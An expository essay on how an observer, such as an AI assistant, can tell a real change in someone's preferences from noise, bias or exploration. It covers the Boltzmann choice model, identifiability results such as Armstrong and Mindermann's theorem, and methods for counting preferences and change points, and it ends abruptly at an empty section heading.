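# Telling a changed preference from noisy, biased or exploratory behaviour

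## What an observer sees when choices do not fit together

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists try to learn what people want by watching what they choose. This is easy enough when a person's choices agree with one another, but often they don't. For example, a user might have an AI assistant order Thai food every Friday for weeks, then ask for Italian one Friday. The assistant will have to suggest something the next week, but several different things could have led to the Italian order.

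Most obviously, the user's taste may have changed. Suppose a set of numbers determines how much the user values each option. This set is the *reward parameter*, written θ, or θ_t when it may change over time. *Preference drift* is any change in it, gradual or sudden, whatever the cause. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a general framework around θ_t, in which a person can value the same event differently in January and in June. Their θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. A narrower θ that includes only values suits the Friday order better, because a user who has merely heard that the Thai kitchen is closed has learned a fact, but their tastes are the same.

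Preferences can drift in different ways. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on learning systems that must drop outdated preferences, simulates two of them. In the sudden version, a user's ranking reverses all at once, so an option worth 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes worth 1. In the gradual version, the values move quickly towards the reversed ranking and then settle. The paper leaves out drift that never stops, on the grounds that real preferences stabilise after a transition. This assumption about people makes the observer's task easier, because an observer can catch up with a preference that has settled.

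Alternatively, θ may not have changed. The Italian order may have been a random error, made because the user was tired or tapped the wrong line on the screen. Errors of this kind are not biased in any one direction, so they tend to average out over many orders.

A systematic bias does not average out over many choices, because it pushes the same way every time. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) consider hyperbolic discounting, a bias that gives too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone with this bias takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In their main example, someone sets out for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. The Friday user could be in the same position if the Italian place delivers in ten minutes and the Thai place in fifty.

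Or the user may have ordered Italian food to find out how good it is. This is exploration, which the review article *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* illustrates with a newcomer to a city who must choose between a favourite restaurant and an untried one that might be better. The review distinguishes random exploration, in which the person sometimes picks an option that looks worse, from directed exploration, in which the person seeks out the options they know least about. An observer who sees only the orders cannot tell random exploration from random error.

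A fifth possibility is that the user's preference is stable but depends on something the assistant cannot see, such as a dinner guest's peanut allergy. Several of these explanations can also apply at once. A user may try Italian food out of curiosity, come to like it more because they have eaten it, and then keep ordering it partly because the app puts the last order at the top of the screen.

### How much inconsistency to expect from noise

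Random error needs a model before anyone can say how much of it is normal. Nearly everyone who works on the problem starts from the same one, the Boltzmann model:

P(a) = exp(β · v(a)) / Σ_b exp(β · v(b))

Here v(a) is the value that θ gives to option a, and the sum runs over every available option. Better options are more likely to be chosen, but never certain to be. The number β, the *rationality coefficient*, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the model as running from completely random choice at β = 0 to perfect choice as β goes to infinity. With two options, only the gap between their values matters. The log odds of choosing Thai, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Thai to the probability of Italian, equal β times the gap.

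Suppose β is 1 and Thai is worth 1 more than Italian. The user then orders Thai with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73% of the time. The other 27% of orders look like reversals, although the user's preference hasn't changed, and consecutive orders differ about 39% of the time. An observer who treated each Italian order as a change in preference would report a change roughly every four weeks.

The user in the example ordered Thai ten times in a row, which would happen only about 4% of the time at these settings, so the gap or β is probably larger. If β times the gap is 3, the user chooses Thai 95% of the time, and a run of ten is more likely than not. Over twenty orders, there is still a 62% chance of at least one Italian order, so a single one on a Friday is almost no evidence of drift.

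Economists can measure a person's attitude to risk by offering a choice, say between $14 for certain and an even chance of $30, or by asking what certain sum would be worth as much as the gamble. The two methods often give different answers, which can happen even when preferences are stable, because both measurements are noisy. Suppose 60% of people prefer the certain money. If choices reveal the true preference nine times in ten and stated sums reveal it six times in ten, 58% will choose the certain money, but only 52% will name a sum that implies they prefer it. Many psychologists had concluded from such disagreements that people have no stable preferences to measure. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) re-examined that conclusion in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, with 747 experiments. In 70–80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when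 naming a sum. Once the researchers allowed for noise and for differences between people, 80–90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences.

However, when O'Donoghue and colleagues looked at people who had done both tasks, and added the assumption that tastes and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The violations had no overall direction, and they point out that a rejection may count against the added assumptions rather than against stable preferences. The instability is also between two ways of asking rather than between two dates. Whether the Friday orders count as evidence of change likewise depends on the observer's model of noise and on how far the record links each person's choices.

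### Where the model comes from, and where it fails

The Boltzmann model goes back to a 1959 axiom by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. As *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states it, the probability of choosing a from a menu A equals the probability of choosing something in a smaller menu B from A, times the probability of choosing a from B alone. For example, the chance of picking pad thai from the whole menu is the chance of picking any dish on the noodle page, times the chance of picking pad thai if the noodle page were the whole menu. It follows that the odds between two dishes do not depend on what else is on the menu, and that each dish has a fixed weight and is chosen in proportion to it. *LESS is More* (2020) explains that Luce's rule becomes the Luce–Shepard choice rule when the weight is an exponential function of reward, and that applying this rule to whole sequences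 of actions gives the Boltzmann model that roboticists use.

Economists reached the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them at that moment, but that the observer cannot see part of the value. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace these logit models from Daniel McFadden's work on single choices in 1973 to Rust's extension to sequences of choices in 1987. If the hidden part is a taste shock, a temporary random change in what an option is worth, and the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the observer sees exactly Boltzmann probabilities. A wide spread of shocks has the same effect as a low β. On this reading, the "noise" in the Friday orders comes from reasons the observer cannot see, such as the dinner guest's allergy, rather than from mistakes.

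A third route to the Boltzmann model, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, came out of computer science in 2008. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. It considers a person who settles for good enough and whose reward falls short of the best available by ε on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description. Choosing the most random one, to avoid assuming anything else about the person, gives the Boltzmann model, with a β that falls as ε grows.

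Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, collects these derivations with several others and adds a new one. Their agreement is a fair reason to use the formula as a default. It is weaker evidence about how people choose, since each derivation starts by assuming something about how choice works, and Pitis offers the new one as a rule for designing agents, not as a description of people. The assumption about fixed odds is also known to fail when options are near-duplicates. Given ten almost identical Thai restaurants and one Italian, all equally good, the formula predicts that 9% of orders will be Italian. A user who first tosses a coin between cuisines will order Italian half the time. With β at 1, an observer fitting the formula to that user's orders would wrongly conclude that the Italian restaurant is worth 2.3 more than each Thai one.

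Exploration can also break the assumption. Thompson sampling, a well-known way to explore, draws a guess about each option from current beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. Pitis gives a small example in which such an explorer favours one option over another by three to one, but by only two to one after a third option is added. A Boltzmann chooser would keep the ratio at three to one.

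Bias is the more pressing problem for present-day AI. Developers often train models by showing people pairs of answers and fitting a scoring rule to their preferences, using a single value of β throughout. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's values as uniform random noise, when real errors are concentrated in particular situations and skewed in particular directions.

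Evans and colleagues gave their model three episodes in which the same person ate twice at the donut shop and once at the cafe, reaching the cafe by a long detour that avoided the shop. A model that allows only for random error infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. Their model, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. Of fifty people who saw the same episodes, 54% (plus or minus seven points) also thought the person preferred the cafe. Both figures are close to 50%, so the example leaves open which preference this person has, but it shows that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one.

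### Inferring rewards, and when it cannot be done

Reward inference, which computer scientists usually call inverse reinforcement learning, means estimating θ from behaviour, given some assumption about how values turn into choices. It already works at large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Estimating θ requires more than predicting the next choice. Evans and colleagues mention a smoker who wishes to quit, and a model could predict every cigarette this person smokes but still be wrong about what they value.

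The estimate can succeed in principle only if the quantity being estimated is identifiable. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines identifiability as whether someone could recover a model's parameters from infinite, exhaustive samples of its output. A quantity is therefore identifiable if no other value of it would have produced the same unlimited data.

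Under the Boltzmann model, choices alone cannot always separate a changed preference from a change in noise. The model multiplies β by value, so choices reveal only their product, as Pitis notes. Suppose the Thai share of orders falls from 73% to 62%. Thai may have lost half its advantage, which is preference drift, or the user may have the same preferences and be choosing half as carefully. A million more orders would fit both explanations equally well. Proofs also show that, more generally, behaviour does not determine the reward function without further assumptions.

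A shortage of data is often also called non-identifiability, but it is a different problem. Suppose the observer knows that β has not moved. The fall from 73% to 62% must then come from a change in θ, and enough orders will reveal it. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the observer needs about 290 orders from before the change and 290 from after. At one order a week, collecting them would take about eleven years. θ is identifiable in this case, but no assistant will ever have that much data. More observation helps only with a shortage of data. Estimating a quantity that is not identifiable requires a new kind of evidence or a new assumption.

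### The assistant's position

In this literature, an assistant is an agent that acts for a person whose θ_t it must infer from the person's actions. The standard formal version is the assistance game, which Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe in *AssistanceZero* as a two-player game with a shared reward function whose parameters only the human knows at the start. Their assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. When it built the walls too high and the human knocked out one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

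That reading of a single contrary act was safe because the human's goal stayed the same for the whole game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the goal θ vary from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot change it. Carroll and colleagues go further and let the assistant's actions change what the person wants.

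The Friday user needs different help in each case, and a wrong guess does different harm. If tastes have changed, the assistant should start suggesting Italian. After a slip, it should keep suggesting Thai and perhaps ask for confirmation before it sends an order. A user who gives in to fast delivery might like the Thai order placed earlier in the day. One who is exploring wants information and some variety, and the assistant should not treat the first Italian meal as a settled preference. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, warn that methods which assume people already act on their preferences, with some noise, can fail when people are still learning what those preferences are. If a guest was at the table, the assistant should ask who is coming next week.

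Sometimes the reason a person's preferences changed determines whether the earlier or later ones should count. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper on how people choose what to learn before a decision, suggests that the earlier preferences seem the right standard if the person gave in to temptation, and the new ones if illness or parenthood changed their circumstances. By that test, the assistant should refuse Alice's order if she gave in to temptation and place it if her circumstances changed, though her message could be word for word the same in both cases.

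## Proofs about what behaviour alone can reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an assistant can never tell whether Alice has given in to temptation just by watching her, however long it watches. The observer in their proof knows far more than any real assistant, including how the world responds to every action and exactly what the person would do in every situation, even situations that never arise. This observer still can't determine from behaviour alone why the person acts that way.

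### Any behaviour fits any preference

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R, set by θ, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p is the rule, rational or not, that turns R into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. Together they produce a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find the right pair.

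Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So a user who orders Thai food every Friday may love it and choose well, or may hate it and have a planner that selects it anyway. Both accounts predict every order correctly, including orders from menus the user has never seen.

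Three of the compatible pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are especially easy to build. The first combines the *indifferent planner*, which outputs π regardless of the reward, with a reward function that is zero everywhere, so the person wants nothing and acts out of something like habit. The second uses the *greedy planner*, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so the person never makes a mistake. The third uses the *anti-greedy planner*, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and reverses the sign of the greedy planner's reward function, so everything the person does is a mistake.

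An assistant has to act on one of these accounts, and choosing the wrong one can serve the user badly. *Regret* is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. In a single choice between two dishes, the largest possible regret is 2, from ordering a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An assistant that always orders Thai risks losing the full 2. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in the worst case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss. Observing the user doesn't lower this figure, because every reward function is compatible with what the user does.

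Computer scientists already knew that behaviour does not fully determine the reward function, but the ambiguities they had found were more limited. With a Boltzmann planner, adding the same number to the value of every dish leaves the person's predicted choices unchanged. When choices have later consequences, the ambiguity is slightly larger, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the reward function is identifiable only up to a potential that depends on the state. Roughly, the observer can add a bonus for arriving in a situation if the same bonus is subtracted on leaving. Rawat and Rust mention an extreme case, in which the observer sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This fits past behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. They suggest that experiments in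 altered environments could resolve the ambiguity. Such experiments would not resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann found, because some planner will also match whatever the person does in the new environments.

### Why choosing the simplest explanation does not help

It seems contrived to suppose that someone hates Thai food and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann test whether that works here. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

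A very short program can recover the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be, because each can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code.

Reversed preferences are just as simple to describe. If a planner and a reward function together best describe a real person, biases included, then putting a minus sign in front of both gives a new pair that produces the same behaviour. The new planner treats each reward function as the old one treated its opposite, so the two signs cancel. The new pair is only two symbols longer, but an assistant that adopted it would work to give the person the opposite of what they want.

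These results hold for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable programming languages, in which steps such as "apply the planner" or "reverse the sign" take little code. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character, and no settled definition of "reasonable" excludes it. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy, so penalising slow programs would not rule it out. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

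Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that favouring simpler pairs misleads the observer also requires the sensible pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this but do not prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the size of every such bias in every situation, which the degenerate pairs leave out.

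This is the weakest part of the argument. A pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce a complicated policy. If people's brains really do contain something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain them too. The same argument would also seem to rule out relying on simplicity in physics, since a physicist could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave the laws of nature empty, yet physicists still rely on it. However, the comparison with physics does little to resolve the problem of sign reversal. Two unnecessary minus signs in a physical theory change none of its predictions, but in an assistant they determine whether it helps the user or works against them, and a difference of two symbols is weak grounds for choosing between those.

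### Adding time

In a blog post on the same argument, Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button repeatedly until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button instead. Even an observer with the agent's complete program has three natural accounts of what it wants. It may have wanted to press the first button all along, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may always have wanted to press the second, in which case the switch freed it from something like an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may have changed which button it enjoys pressing.

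The same three accounts could explain why a user orders Thai food until June and Italian afterwards. They may still prefer Thai but have been giving in to the Italian restaurant's faster delivery since June. They may have preferred Italian all along and ordered Thai to please a flatmate, who moved out in June. Or their taste may have changed.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof does not cover preference drift, but a few lines extend it to that case. Let π_1, π_2, …, π_T be the person's policies at successive dates. Fix any reward function R, and at each date t let p_t be the planner that outputs π_t regardless of the reward. Then p_t(R) = π_t at every date, so a fixed reward function with a changing planner explains the whole history. Alternatively, fix the greedy planner p_g and let R_t give 1 to whatever π_t does and 0 to everything else. Then p_g(R_t) = π_t at every date, so a changing reward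 function with a fixed planner explains the same history. The two accounts also agree on what the person would have done in all other circumstances.

We cannot use simplicity to decide whether only the planner changed or only the reward did. A short program can take either kind of explanation, compute the policies it produces, and convert them into an explanation of the other kind. The shortest explanations of each kind therefore differ in length by at most a fixed amount, however long the history is.

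Under the Boltzmann model, choices reveal only the product of β and value, so a fall in the Thai share of orders from 73% to 27% could mean that either one has changed sign. An observer has to add an assumption to tell which. A negative β would mean that the user had begun to favour the dish they value less. Almost everyone would reject that explanation, and an observer who rules it out by requiring β to be positive can conclude that the user's preference reversed. Tests under the Boltzmann model rely on restrictions of this kind.

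Armstrong and Mindermann consider one sort of change, in which an assistant alters what the person does. Under their definition, an assistant's action overrides the person's reward function, R, if it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour scores poorly according to R. For example, a manipulative advertisement might make someone buy a product they don't value. But an observer must already know R to apply this definition. If R includes a new liking for the product, the same purchase counts as a success.

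### Error or several preferences

Economists have worked on a narrower version of the problem for longer, with more encouraging results. They usually assume that a person ranks the options and picks the highest-ranked one on offer. When no single ranking fits all of a person's choices, a set of several rankings might. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) proposed finding the smallest number of rankings such that every choice is the best available option according to at least one of them.

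In one of their examples, a diner picks chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but picks steak when the menu also has frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes explains both choices, but two rankings do. In general, choices among N options never require more than N − 1 rankings, and when N is large almost every possible pattern of choice requires that many. So if two or three rankings explain a record of choices among many options, the record is unlikely to have come about by chance.

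The number of rankings is harder to interpret as a number of preferences. The diner may see frog's legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen, where the steak is worth ordering. If so, the diner has learned something about the steak, and their tastes haven't changed. Kalai and colleagues also consider someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps out of politeness. This person has one ranking and one simple habit, but explaining their choices requires three rankings when there are eight slices and four when there are sixteen. The method assumes that people choose what they rank highest, so it treats an unusual way of choosing as extra preferences. Kalai and colleagues accept that their approach is crude, and agree with the economist Amartya Sen that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without some information beyond the choices themselves.

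Errors are also a problem for Kalai and colleagues' rule, because it must explain every choice. It would assign two preferences to a user who orders Thai 99 times and taps Italian once by accident. An older method, which Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985, instead finds the single ranking that fits the most choices and treats the rest as errors.

Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, joined the two methods into one rule. It picks the number of preferences k that minimises

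k + λ · ε_k

where ε_k is the smallest number of choices that k preferences leave unexplained, and λ sets how much each unexplained choice counts. Adding a preference costs 1, so it is worthwhile only if it explains more than 1/λ choices that would otherwise be errors. If λ is very small, the rule finds one preference and treats everything else as error. If λ is greater than 1, even one odd choice is enough to justify another preference.

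Liang chooses between these extremes by using an assumed error rate slightly higher than the true one. 1/λ should equal this assumed rate times n, the number of choices in the record. With 100 Friday orders and an assumed rate of 5%, a second preference has to explain more than five orders. Three Italian orders would then count as errors, and thirty would count as a second preference.

Liang's theorem gives conditions under which this rule almost certainly finds the right number of preferences once the record is long enough. In the model, the person has K preferences, each belonging to a context that the observer cannot see, such as eating alone or with guests. Each time, the person picks the best option for the context, with a small probability of error. The errors must be rare, but they need not follow the Boltzmann formula or any other, and they may all go in the same direction.

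The preferences must also differ enough in the choices they lead to. If someone once picks Thai over Italian and once picks Italian over Thai, no single ranking explains both choices. Similarly, K choices of K different options, each made when all K were on offer, require K rankings. Liang's condition is that, if the person made no errors, the number of separate groups of this kind divided by the total number of choices would exceed p̄/(1 − p̄)^K, where p̄ is the assumed error rate. With two preferences and an assumed error rate of 5%, that means more than about 55 clashing pairs per thousand choices.

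In the proof, there are almost certainly fewer than p̄n real errors, so a preference that explains only errors does not justify the penalty for adding it. Each real preference explains at least p̄n choices that the others can't, so omitting one adds a larger penalty than including it. The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of preferences grows. With two preferences, it can be met at error rates up to about 27% at best, but with six, it can't be met even at 10%.

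The count can be wrong even if the person never errs. In Liang's example there are three options, which could be Thai, Indian and Italian food, and the person has three rankings:

- Thai, then Indian, then Italian
- Thai, then Italian, then Indian
- Italian, then Indian, then Thai

The first and third rankings explain every choice that the second could produce. The first, like the second, leads to Thai when all three cuisines are on offer and when the choice is between Thai and Indian. The third, like the second, leads to Italian over Indian. Two preferences therefore always explain the whole record, so no value of λ will recover three.

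Finding out what the preferences are is harder still. Liang proves that if there are three or more, a different set of the same size or smaller always explains the record just as well. Two preferences can be identified only if each one's favourite is the other's least favourite. Liang therefore suggests recovering only the choices that the preferences lead to, such as Thai from a particular menu, without deciding which preference produced which choice. That could be enough to predict orders, but not to determine which preference an assistant ought to serve.

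#### Danish milk

Liang applied the rule to data that Crawford and Pendakur collected on milk purchases by 500 Danish households. Each observation records how much of each of six kinds of milk one household bought in a month, and at what prices. The preferences belong to different households rather than to one person at different times, but the problem of counting them is the same. The table uses Crawford and Pendakur's approximate counts, which Liang treats as exact, and the error rates at which the rule would select each number of preferences.

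| Number of preferences | Observations left unexplained | Observations the last preference adds | Assumed error rate that leads to this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 | above 20% |
| 2 | 79 | 100 | 10.6% to 20% |
| 3 | 26 | 53 | 3.6% to 10.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 1.6% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | below 1.6% |

Five preferences explain all 500 observations, but the fifth explains only eight of them. An analyst who thinks that households make mistakes at least 1.6% of the time would treat those eight as errors. The rest of the table shows that the number of preferences falls from five to one as the assumed error rate rises from 1% to 25%, and both rates are believable for grocery shopping. The milk data do not contain the error rate, so the analyst has to get it from another source.

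### The fewest changes that fit

Liang's rule ignores dates, so a user who likes Thai on weekdays and Italian at weekends could produce the same counts as a user who switched from Thai to Italian in June. Finding two preferences therefore doesn't establish preference drift. The theorem also assumes that contexts keep coming back at a steady rate, which fits the first user but not the second.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do use the order of events. They let the reward function vary over time and look for the history with the fewest switches that still explains the behaviour. To begin with they assume that the observer knows π_t(a|s), the exact probability of each action a in each situation s at each time t. The reward functions that fit are then

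r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) − γ · E[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s)

In this formula, s′ is the situation that follows, γ is the weight on the future and E is an average over what might happen next. The function ν_t gives the value of being in a situation from time t onwards, and the observer is free to choose it. Each choice of ν gives a different history of rewards that fits the behaviour equally well, including histories in which the reward changes at every step.

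Shehab and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the end of the record. It finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward function could explain, marks a switch where that stretch begins, and repeats the process on what is left. They prove that no other solution can have fewer switches, because each stretch reaches as far back as possible. They also prove that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which is unusual because searches for the sparsest solution are generally very hard.

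The theorem establishes the smallest number of changes that could have produced the behaviour, but the person may have changed more often. The result also depends on a demanding model of the person, who follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, with the same β throughout. If a user became more careless about a one-off choice such as dinner, the method would report a change in the reward function. The person in the model also plans with full knowledge of their future reward functions, so a user whose tastes will change in June already takes that into account in January. The model does not allow for preference drift that takes people by surprise, as it often does.

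Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated agents in a five-by-five grid. The agents acted for 50 steps, during which their reward functions changed five times. With exact knowledge of the policy, the algorithm found all five changes. When it had to estimate the policy from examples, it needed eight million runs to find all five. It found 3.5 changes on average with one million runs and 1.1 with 200,000. Because the method allows for sampling error, it tends to miss real changes when data are scarce.

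These runs also repeated the same 50 steps, with the changes at the same moments each time. The algorithm estimates what the agent does at step 20 by comparing that step across many runs. A real user lives through each Friday only once, so an assistant would have to pool data from neighbouring weeks and assume that preferences stayed the same across them.

Other researchers make different assumptions about how preferences change. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) describes two earlier methods, one in which rewards vary smoothly and one in which an agent jumps between goals regardless of how long it has pursued them. The paper argues against the first because animals switch between distinct strategies, and against the second because animals gradually become tired or full. In its own model, past events can trigger a switch. These assumptions can give different dates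 for the preference changes in the same record, and the reasons for choosing one come partly from what biologists know about animals in general.

### Where the restriction comes from

Armstrong and Mindermann found that favouring simple explanations does not help an observer infer preferences, whereas Liang uses simplicity successfully, as do Shehab and colleagues. These results are compatible because Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, while the others restrict it. Liang allows only people who usually pick the best option for the context, and Shehab and colleagues allow only the Boltzmann rule with a known β. Under these restrictions, an observer cannot simplify an explanation by moving complexity from the reward function into the planner, so a short explanation becomes informative about preferences. But the restrictions were assumed rather than inferred from the data. If a person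 always picked the worst option, Liang's rule would find no errors and infer a single preference, the reverse of the person's real one.

A systematic bias causes a more ordinary version of this mistake. Suppose the Italian restaurant offers ten-minute delivery on thirty Fridays out of a hundred, and the user gives in each time and regrets it later. Liang's rule would count this as a second preference. The theorem covers only people who rarely err in any context, so it does not apply to this user, who errs every time the offer appears. But the observer cannot check that condition from the orders, because a user who truly prefers a quick Italian meal to a slow Thai one would have placed the same orders.

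Assumptions about noise matter in the same way. O'Donoghue and colleagues work out which combinations of choices and stated valuations could come from people with stable preferences. If errors are symmetric but may be larger for people with certain preferences, stable preferences can produce a wide range of combinations. If errors are also independent of preferences, some of those combinations become evidence of instability. Limits on the number of preferences matter too. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies people whose choices combine several utility functions, or "reasons", and finds that, under one further assumption, five reasons are generally enough to account for each "mistake". An observer who allows unlimited reasons would hardly ever have to call a choice a mistake.

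Even with a narrow set of planners, an observer who does not know what a person experienced may be unable to tell two explanations of their choices apart. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who learns from experience which option is best, and an observer who sees only the user's choices. Suppose the user remembers 90% of good meals as good, but also remembers 30% of bad meals as good. If one restaurant serves a good meal 50% of the time and another does so 80% of the time, the user will remember 60% of meals at the first and 78% at the second as good. A user with an accurate memory would behave in exactly the same way if the restaurants really had those rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on the choices alone can distinguish the two users better than guessing.

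An observer can sometimes settle the question by making one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias will explain the failures away and stay. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of such failures can identify this kind of bias if the user is already confident enough in the option. The test does not work for every bias. For example, someone who forgets some good meals but remembers every bad one accurately will respond to repeated failures just as an unbiased user would. Proofs about people who are still learning what they like, or who revise an earlier plan, also need assumptions about the planner, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out a proof without them.

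The main reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that some restrictions on the planner are well supported by what people know about one another. Nobody seriously believes that a friend hates the food they have ordered for years and was never able to choose anything else. People usually eat when they are hungry, pull their hands away from hot pans, and correct a mistyped order when someone points it out. Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept this. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they infer that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, and they call these *normative assumptions*. They hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be enough to infer a person's preferences.

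Some of this knowledge could come from looking at how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see whether she was calculating odds or reading his manner could tell which reward function she had, but only by making assumptions about what her mental processes represent.

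The reply succeeds against the strangest explanations. A perfectly anti-rational planner conflicts with nearly everything people believe about each other, so an observer loses little by excluding it. But excluding the three degenerate pairs still leaves similar ones, such as a pair whose planner is sensible except on Fridays, when it is indifferent, and each of these needs its own reason for exclusion. People also agree less as the cases become more ordinary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. The user who moved to Italian food in June may have new tastes or may have been giving in to fast delivery. This is one of the ordinary cases, and sensible people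 who knew the user well could disagree about it.

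## Tests that work once a model of noise is assumed

Suppose an observer accepts the Boltzmann model and requires β to be positive. This excludes nearly all the strange planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, but β can still vary, as when the person gets tired or stops reading the menu. If the person's choice probabilities change, θ or β must have changed. A change in θ often affects choices differently from a change in β, and the observer can check for the difference.

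### Comparing the odds for different pairs

At time t, the log odds of choosing option a over option b are

β_t · (v_t(a) − v_t(b))

A change in β alone multiplies the log odds of every pair by the same positive number, so their signs and the ratios between them stay the same. Most changes in θ affect some pairs more than others, so they alter the ratios.

Suppose a user's log odds are 2 for choosing Thai over Italian and 1 for choosing Indian over Mexican, so the user picks Thai 88% of the time and Indian 73% of the time. If the log odds later fall to 1 and 0.5, halving β would explain both changes, because the first is still twice the second. If they become −1 and 1, no change in β fits, because β would have to change sign for one pair and stay the same for the other. A change in β alone also couldn't explain log odds of 1 and 1, even though neither preference has reversed.

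This test can establish preference drift but cannot rule it out. If a user loses interest in food generally, and every difference between dishes matters half as much, the log odds halve for every pair, just as they would if the user chose half as carefully. With only two dishes, there is no ratio of log odds to compare, and only a reversal is informative.

Economists call β the scale parameter and, according to the OECD, usually set it to one. This does no harm within one dataset, but it can mislead anyone who compares two. *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, by Davis, Burton and Kragt, gives examples of estimates misread this way in published papers.

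Some researchers do allow β to be negative. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots on comparisons from several judges, and give each judge a coefficient that is negative if the judge consistently favours the worse behaviour. The comparisons then determine the values only up to an added constant and an overall change of sign. The method chooses the sign by assuming that reliable judges outnumber hostile ones, and it chose correctly about 99% of the time in simulations where this was true. An observer of a single user could treat the months before and after June as two judges, but neither would be in the majority. If every preference reversed in June, the user might have new tastes or a negative β. A negative β alone would not explain the change from (2, 1) to (−1, 1), because it would have reversed both pairs.

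### The same choices eleven months apart

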